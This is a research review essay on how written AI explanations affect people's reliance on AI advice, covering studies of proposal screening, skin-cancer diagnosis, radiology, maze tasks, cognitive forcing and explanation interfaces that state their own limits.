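Unlike Park and colleagues' study, several experiments from 2025 and 2026 included a group that saw no reasoning. Some participants saw only an AI recommendation, while others saw the same recommendation with a written explanation. This is comparison A, but the outcome is whether participants accepted wrong recommendations.

### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

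MIT Solve runs annual competitions for projects that tackle social problems. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in the first round of MIT Solve's 2024 health equity challenge. The 228 screeners saw entries drawn from a set of 48 and decided whether each was good enough for the next round. The researchers counted 72 screeners as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, funded it or reviewed for it. The other 156 were community screeners.

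GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with GPT-4's written explanation.

Screeners who saw AI recommendations, with or without an explanation, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than screeners without AI. When GPT-4 failed an entry on an objective criterion, one that rests on measurable facts, the explanation made no significant difference. When the criterion was subjective, screeners followed the recommendation 12 points more often if they saw an explanation. Experts and community screeners responded similarly.

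The effect on the quality of decisions is less clear, and the team's account of it has changed. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a 2025 conference paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, covers 3,002 decisions and reports that screeners did better with either kind of AI help than without any, but no better with explanations than with bare recommendations. The abstract of a November 2026 talk, published by the research group TECHNIS, compares the screeners' decisions with those of independent experts. By that standard, only bare recommendations improved decisions. Screeners who saw explanations were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, "substantially increasing false negatives", meaning rejections of entries that the experts would have advanced. The abstract doesn't give the size of the increase.

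According to the technology consultancy Okoone's summary of the 2026 paper, screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time in both AI conditions, while those working without AI reached the same decision as GPT-4 54% of the time. If these figures are right, most of the rise in agreement came from the recommendation itself, and the explanations mattered mainly for certain rejections.

It's odd that agreement rose but decisions didn't improve. Suppose GPT-4 was right three times out of four, and explanations persuaded people equally often whether it was right or wrong. Eight extra agreements would then add six correct decisions and two errors. For quality to stay the same, the extra agreements must be wrong about as often as right. Perhaps explanations were most persuasive when GPT-4 was wrong, or GPT-4 was wrong about half the time in the cases where explanations changed people's decisions.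 The overall effect may also have been too small to measure.

Okoone also reports that explanations reduced false positives, the weak entries that screeners let through. You would expect fewer false positives and more false negatives if the explanations had simply made screeners more willing to reject entries. The benchmark is also an opinion, since nobody knows yet which of the rejected projects would have succeeded.

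### Diagnosing skin conditions

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports a similar comparison. In it, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, once with AI help and once without. An image classifier labelled 10 of the 12 correctly.

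One group saw only the classifier's prediction and how confident it was. The other groups saw the prediction with a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, with similar photographs, or with a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with judging without AI, in percentage points:

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 photographs |
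|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Press reports have given some of these figures as percentages, which makes them easy to misread. The figures are consistent as percentage points, since +13.4 on 10 photographs and −21.1 on 2 average out to +7.7. Average accuracy without AI was 69.7%, so a fall of 21.1 points is large.

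When the AI was wrong, the written explanation thus made lay people's errors worse than the bare prediction did. Xu and colleagues estimated the extra harm at 4.8 points (p = 0.035) after adjusting for differences between participants.

The written explanation seems to have made people follow the AI about 50% more, whether its advice was right or wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, it made the gain from right advice 1.56 times as large and the loss from wrong advice 1.45 times as large. Comparing these ratios is fairer than comparing the gains and losses in the table directly, which could make wrong explanations look more convincing than right ones. People judging alone were already right about 70% of the time, so if the photographs were equally hard, correct advice could fix at most 30 judgments in 100, while wrong advice could spoil 70.

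Following the classifier more was a good policy for these participants on average, because it was right 83% of the time and they were right less often. If they had reacted the same way to a classifier with accuracy below about 58%, the explanation would have been harmful overall. But even here, the explanation made participants' decisions worse when the classifier was wrong, and those are the cases an overseer is usually there to catch.

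The explanations are also more like incomplete ones than a reader would expect from the word "wrong". Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented clinical signs, but it often cited ambiguous ones that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the classifier had labelled an atypical but benign mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Someone without medical training may not know that a harmless mole can be lopsided too.

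Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a news article from MIT, reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. That would matter a lot here, since a vague explanation leaves a lot out. But the 2025 version makes a narrower comparison. When the AI was right, people gained more from poor written explanations than from poor heat maps or poorly matched photographs. This doesn't establish that poor text convinced them more than good text did.

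#### Were the doctors really more resistant?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. The doctors saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. On average, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without AI. An AI prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and a prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference between these two gains was not statistically significant.

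Wrong AI predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors' expertise protected them. It may have, but their accuracy was already so low that it could not fall much. A doctor who would have got the diagnosis wrong anyway can switch to the AI's wrong answer without changing the score. To find out whether the doctors resisted bad advice, we would need to know how often they adopted it.

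As a check, the researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students, and more of the students were "deferential", meaning they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. This supports the idea that expertise helps, but the measure has a similar weakness. If the cases were equally hard, a doctor with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would still have a 78% chance of answering incorrectly in both of two cases where the AI was wrong.

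The timing of the AI's answer may also matter. When doctors saw it before giving their own, the share who were deferential rose most in the group with written explanations, by 19 points. Expertise may protect doctors less if they haven't yet formed an opinion.

### Experiments that found no effect or a benefit

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found no effect of explanations on accuracy. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 320 people, who predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts about the person. Three-quarters also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. They used only cases where GPT-4o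 made the same prediction with all three styles.

People who read the neutral explanation followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw the prediction alone, but average accuracy didn't differ significantly among the four groups. An exploratory analysis found that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, which may explain the accuracy result. People seemed to become less selective about when to follow the AI.

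However, the study may not have been large enough to rule out a small benefit. GPT-4o was right roughly 70% of the time on these tasks, so if explanations had made people follow 5% more of its predictions, right and wrong alike, accuracy would have risen by only 2 points. That is less than the margin of error, which is about 3 points for a difference between groups of 80 people making 20 decisions each. Marusich and colleagues compared GPT-4o's explanations with text from newer models and don't expect newer models to change the results much, but they haven't tested the newer text on people.

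*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists did better with step-by-step explanations. The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The other groups received from GPT-4 either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group scored 7.2 points higher than the group given little or no explanation (p = 0.040) and 12.2 points higher than the radiologists working alone.

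But the recommendations with and without reasoning differed, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned this way, compared with 75% when it gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A radiologist who followed every recommendation would have gained 5 percentage points from that difference alone. The benefit remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format, though this also removed the cases where help could make the most difference.

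Step-by-step reasoning didn't make radiologists much more likely to accept wrong diagnoses. They adopted 30% of them with the reasoning and 25% to 31% without it. They did much worse with the list format, adopting a wrong first diagnosis 63% of the time when the accompanying explanation was correct and 80% of the time when it wasn't. This is surprising for a format designed to present alternatives, and the figures are hard to trust because there were few wrong cases.

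Other experts have also benefited from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a study of 76 dermatologists, average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with plain AI support to 82.7% with explanations, although 34 dermatologists improved and 20 got worse. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to correctly identified melanomas and correctly identified harmless moles, so diagnosing melanoma more often would not by itself explain the gain. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports a larger benefit in manufacturing, where domain experts with explainable AI had a median error rate one-fifth that of experts with unexplained AI.

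One 2026 result that seemed to point strongly the other way is now less certain. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), Cohen, Kraus and colleagues found that people caught 16.2% of a model's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that its answer was right. In an August revision, the researchers reported that differences among their four forms of support weren't statistically significant (p = 0.055). The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because people can use a low probability to identify which answers to doubt.

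### Persuasion, less checking or reasonable updating

There are at least three reasons people might follow a recommendation more often when it comes with an explanation. Fluent writing may persuade them whether or not the reasoning is sound, they may read the explanation instead of checking the case themselves, or they may learn something from it and sensibly change their minds.

Marusich and colleagues found that neutral text had the clearest effect and that agreement tapered off with extremely persuasive text. Participants may have distrusted its exaggerated and manipulative language. If persuasive writing were the main cause, agreement should have kept rising as the text became more persuasive. In the MIT Solve data, agreement was higher when explanations were more persuasive or were consistent across criteria. But GPT-4 could probably write a more persuasive case against entries with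 obvious flaws, many of which screeners would have rejected anyway. The Marusich experiment is better evidence on wording because the researchers varied the style themselves.

Lane's team favours the second explanation. In their 2026 abstract, they attribute the results to persuasive text that replaced independent checking and so suppressed "productive overrides", in which someone correctly rejects a bad recommendation. The team's earlier mouse-tracking data fit this only partly. Screeners who clicked more when GPT-4 had failed an entry on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had seen an explanation. So explanations didn't stop everyone from checking, and may have given some people something specific to check. It's also unclear which came first, since, as the team acknowledges, a screener who already disagreed with GPT-4 might have clicked around for reasons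 to overrule it.

The split between objective and subjective criteria is more helpful. Explanations increased agreement only on subjective criteria, where screeners had no clear fact to compare them with. That would make sense if people check explanations when they easily can. It also fits the argument, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, that explanations help when checking them is easier than doing the task. But the split doesn't prove that screeners checked less on subjective criteria, because they may have checked just as carefully and found nothing decisive.

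If people update reasonably on explanations, their agreement with the AI should rise more when it is right, because explanations of right answers should be more convincing, on average, than explanations of wrong ones. In the skin study, agreement rose by about the same proportion whether the AI was right or wrong, and in the Marusich experiment, the rise was largely in agreement with wrong predictions. Neither result suggests that people learned much from the explanations about when to trust the AI. The radiologists may have learned this, since they know enough to judge the reasoning, but that is hard to establish because GPT-4's own accuracy also changed.

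The classifier's accuracy in the skin study can't justify the extra agreement from people who saw explanations. People who saw only the predictions used the same classifier and had just as much reason to defer to it, because the explanations gave no better grounds for trusting its accuracy. Following an AI more often can still be reasonable for someone who can't judge its explanations. Lay people in the study averaged 75.8% with AI help and would have scored 83% by accepting every prediction.

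A better test would give people the same recommendation with sound reasons, unsound reasons or no reasons, keep the prose equally fluent in both explanations, and record which parts of the case people opened before deciding. If people are persuaded only by fluency, both explanations should raise agreement equally, but if they are weighing the reasons, the sound ones should raise it more. If explanations replace checking, people who read one should open less of the case than people who see only the recommendation.

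### From accepting errors to missing omissions

None of these experiments measured whether people detected an omitted factor. To treat them as evidence about hidden dependencies, we have to assume that people who accept more wrong outputs also notice fewer gaps. But a screener might notice that GPT-4's explanation omits an entry's main strength and still reject the entry, because she assumes the model's recommendation is more reliable than her own judgment.

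We also have to assume that hidden dependencies are like errors. A viewer who knows what to look for can see that a wrong diagnosis conflicts with something in the photograph, but nothing in the loan application contradicted what the officer saw on the screen.

Finally, no group received a complete explanation, and a complete one might have had the same effect. The explanations did have gaps. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's text gives plausible reasons for a recommendation but doesn't describe how the model arrived at it. In the skin study, one system made the prediction and another wrote the explanation afterwards. But the researchers didn't choose what to leave out or ask participants what might be missing.

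A bare recommendation leaves out even more, but anyone can see that it comes without reasons, so people may ask more questions about it than about an explained one. Suppose the skin classifier had learned to call a mole melanoma whenever a ruler appeared in the photograph, because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. GPT-4V could have accurately described the mole's uneven border without mentioning the ruler. The experiment would have recorded whether people accepted the diagnosis, but not whether anyone wondered about the ruler, or whether more people would have wondered about it without an explanation.

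## Maze tasks where explanations reduced overreliance

Experiments with mazes provide the best evidence that explanations can help people reject wrong outputs. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) report five studies with 731 people recruited online. In large mazes, people who saw the AI's route accepted far fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

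### Weighing the cost of a check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a choice, though not always a conscious one. Earlier researchers had often blamed it on mental biases or misplaced trust. A person who receives an AI's answer can accept it, check it or solve the problem alone. Accepting takes almost no effort, while the other two options take more effort but make a mistake less likely. People choose whichever option seems most worth the effort.

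On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. Many explanations don't. For example, if an AI answers a question about a passage and gives a paragraph of reasons, checking the reasons can take as long as reading the passage. The account predicts that explanations should help most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to use. It also predicts that people should check more when a right answer is worth more to them.

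### Harder mazes, harder explanations and higher pay

Each maze had four possible exits, and only one connected to the start. The researchers simulated the AI by choosing its answers in advance. They made 80% of the answers correct, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot tests. When an answer was wrong, the explanation showed a route that went through a wall.

In the first study, 340 people solved mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Half saw only the AI's answer, and half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. The table gives the approximate rates at which a typical participant accepted wrong answers, calculated from regression coefficients in an earlier version of the study, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), *When Do XAI Methods Work?*

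| Maze | Answer only | Answer and highlighted route |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 25 × 25 | 20% | 9% |
| 50 × 50 | 67% | 27% |

Explanations clearly reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes. Accuracy also rose there, so people weren't just rejecting more answers indiscriminately, which would have lowered accuracy because most of the AI's answers were right.

As the researchers had predicted, explanations made no difference in the smallest mazes. But almost nobody accepted a wrong answer in those mazes anyway, so there was little for an explanation to improve. The result is weak support for the cost-benefit account.

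The second study is more convincing. Another 170 people received the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information as the highlighting but took much more work to follow. In the medium and large mazes, this group accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighting, and about as many as people who saw no explanation.

In the fourth study, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer. The higher bonus cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 60%. The benefit of highlighting appeared again with these new participants.

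The fifth study measured how much its 76 participants valued explanations. They chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation too. The offer for the explained version started at 50 credits, then rose or fell depending on what the person chose. In medium mazes, people gave up about 25 credits for a highlighted route and about 7 for written directions. These were small sums, since 100 credits were worth 10 cents, but people gave up more for the explanation that saved them more work.

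Mazes suit the theory unusually well. Vasconcelos and colleagues first tried questions about Wikipedia articles, with the answer highlighted in the text. They stopped two preregistered studies early when the predicted effects didn't appear, then switched to mazes. They suspect, plausibly, that even their longer articles were too easy to skim. The maze result is solid, since they preregistered the study and then replicated the result, but it's less clear how many real decisions resemble a maze. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take substantially less work to check than doing the task itself.

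### The route that stopped at a wall

The third study included what the researchers called an "incomplete explanation". To test whether a sufficiently obvious explanation could eliminate overreliance, they added two small groups, both working on the largest mazes. When the AI's route crossed a wall, 16 people saw the highlighting stop there, and another 15 saw the rest of the route in blue. The researchers compared both groups with the 85 people who had seen each of the earlier versions: the answer alone, the written directions and the ordinary highlighting.

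Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong answer. The group whose route stopped early did clearly better than people who saw only the answer or the written directions, but not clearly better than those who saw the full highlighted route. If ordinary highlighting led to 27% overreliance, the estimate for the route that stopped early would be about 8%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 38%. Leaving out the end of the route may therefore have reduced overreliance a lot or increased it slightly.

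Even the blue group's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because each person saw only about three wrong answers, or roughly 45 across the group. If 18% of people would sometimes accept a wrong route marked in blue, a group of 15 would include no such people about one time in 20. The researchers also recruited the two small groups separately and had not registered any predictions about them.

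Even a larger sample wouldn't make this a test of hidden dependencies, because correct routes always reached an exit. A route that stopped short was therefore a reliable sign that the AI was wrong, and it drew attention to where the error was. The women's college on the loan officer's chart gave no such sign. The blue highlighting helped even more than the incomplete routes, but it needed software that could recognise an illegal move, and a real system with that ability could have corrected its answer.

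The other wrong routes in the maze studies were invalid explanations because they included a step through a wall. These studies show that the right display can help people catch a visible error.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more broadly that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. A maze can take a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a highlighted route. When a model predicts that a loan applicant will repay late, a chart of the factors behind the prediction shows how the model reached it, but doesn't let the loan officer verify that it is correct.

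Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In all five tasks where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people given only the AI's answers and confidence scores also outperformed both. This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already published. Someone else might have classified the tasks differently.

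In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found a pattern that seems to contradict the maze studies. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options. A logistic regression model suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they chose without AI. The table shows how often people chose the model's wrong answer, calculated from the published coefficients.

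| Difficulty | No AI | AI answer only | AI answer and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (3 biographies) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (8 biographies) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (3 biographies) | 51% | 74% | 77% |

Here the explanations seemed to help with easy choices but not with hard ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that the two experiments used different kinds of difficulty. A larger maze takes more work but still has one right answer that anyone can confirm, while a hard biography supports more than one answer, and more effort may not settle it. One easy biography described an elementary school teacher whom the model had labelled a professor. One hard biography described a psychologist's research and PhD studies, and the model had labelled him a professor too. Highlighted words can expose the first mistake but give readers little help with the second.

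This evidence is fairly thin. The difference between 21% and 13% was not significant on its own, although the overall change in the effect with difficulty was (p = 0.039). The analysis also did not account for differences between individual biographies, so one or two unusual ones could have produced much of the pattern. If the pattern holds up, it is worrying for loan officers, because lending decisions are usually hard in the way the biographies were. Two applicants with identical forms can turn out differently, and further checking would not show which one will repay.

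*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) compared partial explanations with full ones and with none. Some participants looked for shortest paths and others corrected spelling and grammar, and all of them received a suggested solution. The researchers thought a partial explanation might make people think harder. Partial explanations did reduce overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

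This is direct evidence that incomplete explanations don't always make people more accepting. But someone correcting a sentence can read all of it, including the parts the explanation doesn't cover.

Work with language models also supports the importance of checking. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), written explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. People who saw explanations, sources or both were also less likely to ask follow-up questions. They may have had fewer questions left, but people who stop asking won't learn what an explanation has omitted.

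### When the missing factor is not on the screen

Fok and Weld describe two variations on the maze that help show where the account might fail. In one, the highlighted route stops nine-tenths of the way to the exit. They expect this explanation to work nearly as well as a full one, because a reader can easily trace the rest. In the other, the task is to find the nearest of three exits, and the AI highlights a route to only one of them. Every step of that route is legal, but the answer also depends on the lengths of the two missing routes. They predict that this explanation would not help much, but that showing all three routes would.

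The single route to the nearest exit is a valid but incomplete explanation, but the maze still contains everything a patient reader needs to find and measure the other routes. By contrast, the loan officer's screen may not show which colleges admit only women. If she checks that the applicant attended the college and that the model counted it against the applicant, both checks will succeed.

Even a computer program can pass every available check and still be wrong. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) discusses ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Countless rules fit all of a puzzle's examples but fail on the test case.

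#### A worked example

Suppose the loan officer's screen gives three reasons for a rejection, and she can check each against the file in one minute. Suppose also that 1 in 20 explanations contains a wrong figure, that her check would catch 90% of these, and that catching one saves the bank the equivalent of 200 minutes of work. The expected saving is

0.05 × 0.9 × 200 = 9 minutes.

The check takes three minutes, so it's worth doing.

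Now suppose that 1 in 20 rejections has a hidden dependency and that missing one is just as costly. The officer doesn't know what to look for. She could ask whether each of the three factors stands in for gender, race, age, religion or disability, which gives her 15 possible links to investigate. At 10 minutes each, that takes 150 minutes. She might still miss some, because the real link isn't on her list or her records don't reveal it. If the search would find 60% of hidden dependencies, the expected saving is

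0.05 × 0.6 × 200 = 6 minutes.

She would be sensible to check the stated reasons and skip the search. Missing a hidden dependency would have to be 25 times as harmful before the search was worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is probably realistic, because she can check the stated reasons one by one, while a search for unstated ones has to cover as many as she can imagine.

The bank has more reason to search for the link than a single officer does, because the same proxy can affect many applicants. If finding one link prevented 50 bad decisions instead of one, the expected saving would be 300 minutes, and someone should do the search once. An officer who considers one application at a time has no reason to do it.

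She is also unlikely to learn that she should have searched. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They choose based on how reliable they think the AI is and revise that belief after seeing the outcome. A loan officer rarely gets this feedback after a rejection, because she can't see whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

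#### Is cost the main obstacle?

The effort of checking can't be the only reason people miss omissions. In Enke's number experiment, a one-line hint about the hidden numbers improved people's estimates even though it didn't make the arithmetic easier.

The cost-benefit account applies best when people know that checking is an option. Everyone in the maze studies could see that a route might cross a wall. A loan officer who has never considered that an applicant's college could stand in for gender can't decide whether that possibility is worth investigating. Paying her more for correct decisions might make her compare the stated reasons with the file more carefully without leading her to look for anything else.

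An incomplete explanation could help her catch more wrong figures but might make her less likely to notice hidden dependencies. She can confirm its three reasons in three minutes and move on, whereas without it she might read the whole application to form her own view, and perhaps wonder about the college. The maze studies couldn't have detected this trade-off, because every wrong answer in them came with an error that people could see.

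## Interfaces that show where an explanation stops

Partial explanations reduced overreliance in the 2025 experiments, in which 264 people looked for shortest paths and another 210 corrected text. The gaps in those explanations were unusually easy to deal with, because anyone who saw a partial explanation could tell where the reasoning broke off and work out the rest. In the pruned fault trees, the edited chains of thought and the loan officer's chart, nothing showed readers where the gap was, so incomplete explanations like these may still make people less careful.

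The results for partial explanations therefore fit the rest of the evidence, and suggest that an omission does little harm when it is signalled and readers can fill it in themselves. Designers have tried to get similar benefits by slowing people down, adding a second explanation, or stating what an explanation doesn't cover.

### Making people think before they accept

Partial explanations are a form of cognitive forcing, which means adding steps to an interface that make people think before they accept an output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or have to consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first.

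Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, introduced cognitive forcing as a remedy for overreliance on AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. Some people immediately saw its suggestions, the ingredients it had recognised and how much carbohydrate each replacement would save. Others saw the same information only after a forcing step: waiting 30 seconds, clicking a button to ask for it, or giving their own answer.

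The AI's errors are interesting here because the researchers created them by having it overlook the main source of carbohydrates. On a plate of chicken, broccoli and rice, for example, it might list the chicken and broccoli but not the rice. This isn't a hidden dependency, because the suggestion didn't depend on the rice. But it does test whether people notice that something is missing from a list when they could find it by looking at the photograph. These are the results for the meals the AI got wrong:

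| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Suggestion and explanation after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points that people lost when they had the AI's help. The three kinds of step did about equally well. Nobody saw a suggestion without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from the incomplete list and how much from the suggestion itself.

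Across all the meals, people did no better with a forcing step (57% correct) than without one (56%). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point gain on those should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. The averages imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%. The forcing steps apparently led people to reject good suggestions as well as bad ones.

People also found the system more complex when it included a forcing step (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Their trust in it and their wish to use it were slightly lower, but not significantly. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that relies on user ratings has a reason to choose a design that leads to worse decisions in those cases.

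Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the forcing steps mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning people who enjoy mental effort. The evidence for this is weak. On the meals the AI got wrong, the share of these people who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29%, but the share among everyone else rose almost as much, from 9% to 26%. The gap in gains was wider on a stricter measure that also required the best replacement, where the two groups gained 9 and 3 points respectively. Only the first gain was significant, but that doesn't establish that the two gains differ.

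*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out the more basic limitation that cognitive forcing still explains only the machine's own decision. A loan officer who waits 30 seconds then reads the same three reasons for the rejection. Making her own decision first might help more, because she would read the application before the chart could direct her attention. If she decided to approve the loan, she might then ask why the college counted against the applicant. But if she also decided to reject it, there would be no disagreement to prompt that question.

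### Removing the last step

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested another visible gap. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, and could change their answer.

One group received advice about the jars without the final calculation, so they had to do the arithmetic to learn what GPT-4o recommended. On the LSAT questions, the same group read an argument for one option without being told which one. Another group received the full advice with a disclaimer that the model "may not have complete information about your context".

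The table shows how often people rejected advice that differed from their first answer. For the jars, rejecting advice means not moving the estimate towards it at all. The d′ values, calculated from the published rates, measure how well people told bad advice from good.

| Task | Advice | Rejected bad advice | Rejected good advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | Full | 44% | 34% | 0.26 |
| LSAT | Full, with disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 |
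| LSAT | Answer only implied | 63% | 42% | 0.53 |
| Jars | Full | 15% | 9% | 0.30 |
| Jars | Full, with disclaimer | 22% | 9% | 0.57 |
| Jars | Last step removed | 43% | 33% | 0.26 |

When the jar advice left out its last step, people rejected bad advice almost three times as often. But they also rejected far more of the good advice, and their ability to tell the two apart (d′) hardly changed. Some may have decided the arithmetic wasn't worth the effort. Partial explanations reduced overreliance, but they might also have made people reject more good advice.

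The disclaimer, which used the same wording every time, was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice on the LSAT questions (p = 0.04). But Bo and colleagues tested three changes on two tasks, so one result at that level could easily be luck. The disclaimer also had no significant effect on the jar estimates when the researchers counted any movement towards the advice as following it.

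The visible gap also required more effort from people. Relative to the time they had spent on their first answer, people in the jar task who had to finish the calculation spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who got the full version. People rated the advice as less helpful when it had any of the changes, including the disclaimer.

### Pairing one explanation with another

A designer can add a second explanation that fills a gap in the first, rather than making the reader fill it. Xuan and colleagues proposed such "complementary explanations" in 2025, defining the second as one that supplies information the first leaves out and readers are likely to get wrong.

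Their example is a model that predicts the risk of a heart attack. A chart shows that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's high score, followed by blood pressure and lack of exercise. The patient might conclude that lowering his cholesterol would be enough, which the chart doesn't show. A counterfactual could tell him that the smallest change that would give a low-risk result is to lower his blood pressure and exercise more. On its own, the counterfactual might make him think cholesterol hardly matters, but the chart corrects that.

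The proposal gives four criteria for a good pair. The second explanation should contain something new, may be broader or more detailed than the first, shouldn't repeat much of it, and should share enough with it for a reader to connect the two. Xuan and colleagues express part of this as a formula for the information that explanation Y adds to explanation X:

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount that X and Y share. If a counterfactual conveyed five facts and the chart already showed two of them, the counterfactual would add three. A pair with no overlap would have the largest gain, but readers might not see how the two explanations fit together. The formula is more a way of thinking about pairs than a precise measurement, because the paper suggests only rough ways to estimate H, such as an explanation's length or the number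 of features it includes.

The loan officer's chart could also come with a counterfactual, which might show that the model would have predicted repayment if the applicant had gone to Kenyon instead of Bryn Mawr. An officer who knew that only Bryn Mawr was a women's college might then see the problem. A display of the number of women at each college would be more direct, and the diagram that Goyal and colleagues showed their participants was similar. But somebody has to suspect that gender matters before choosing such a display.

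The 2025 paper didn't test any pairs on people. The interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, published the following year, suggest that showing several explanations together isn't enough. Xuan and colleagues gave nine people a dashboard with three explanations of the same credit decision, which together answered every question the researchers asked. Most interviewees didn't match each question to the right explanation, and tended instead to pick a favourite and use it for everything. One person wrongly inferred a factor's importance from the shape of its curve, saw that the chart gave a similar ranking, and took this as confirmation that curves show importance.

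A chatbot that answered people's questions with the relevant explanation didn't reliably correct these mistakes either. It never told them why the first explanation couldn't answer their question.

### Telling people what an explanation doesn't cover

A scope statement gives the limits of an explanation. The 2025 proposal includes an example scope statement for a diabetes model, with a warning that the explanation applies only to this patient and doesn't imply that glucose is the most important factor in every case. But an explanation leaves out so much that a full list of its limits would overwhelm the reader.

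Xuan and colleagues avoided this in their online credit-limit quiz experiment by stating a limit only when it became relevant. Each of the 316 participants saw either a chart or curves. One group received only the explanation and a brief note on what it showed. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation couldn't answer their question and why. A third group's chatbot did the same and then showed a second explanation that could.

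Afterwards, everyone answered questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The table shows how often people correctly chose "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Help received | Chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Brief note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that stated limits and added a second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

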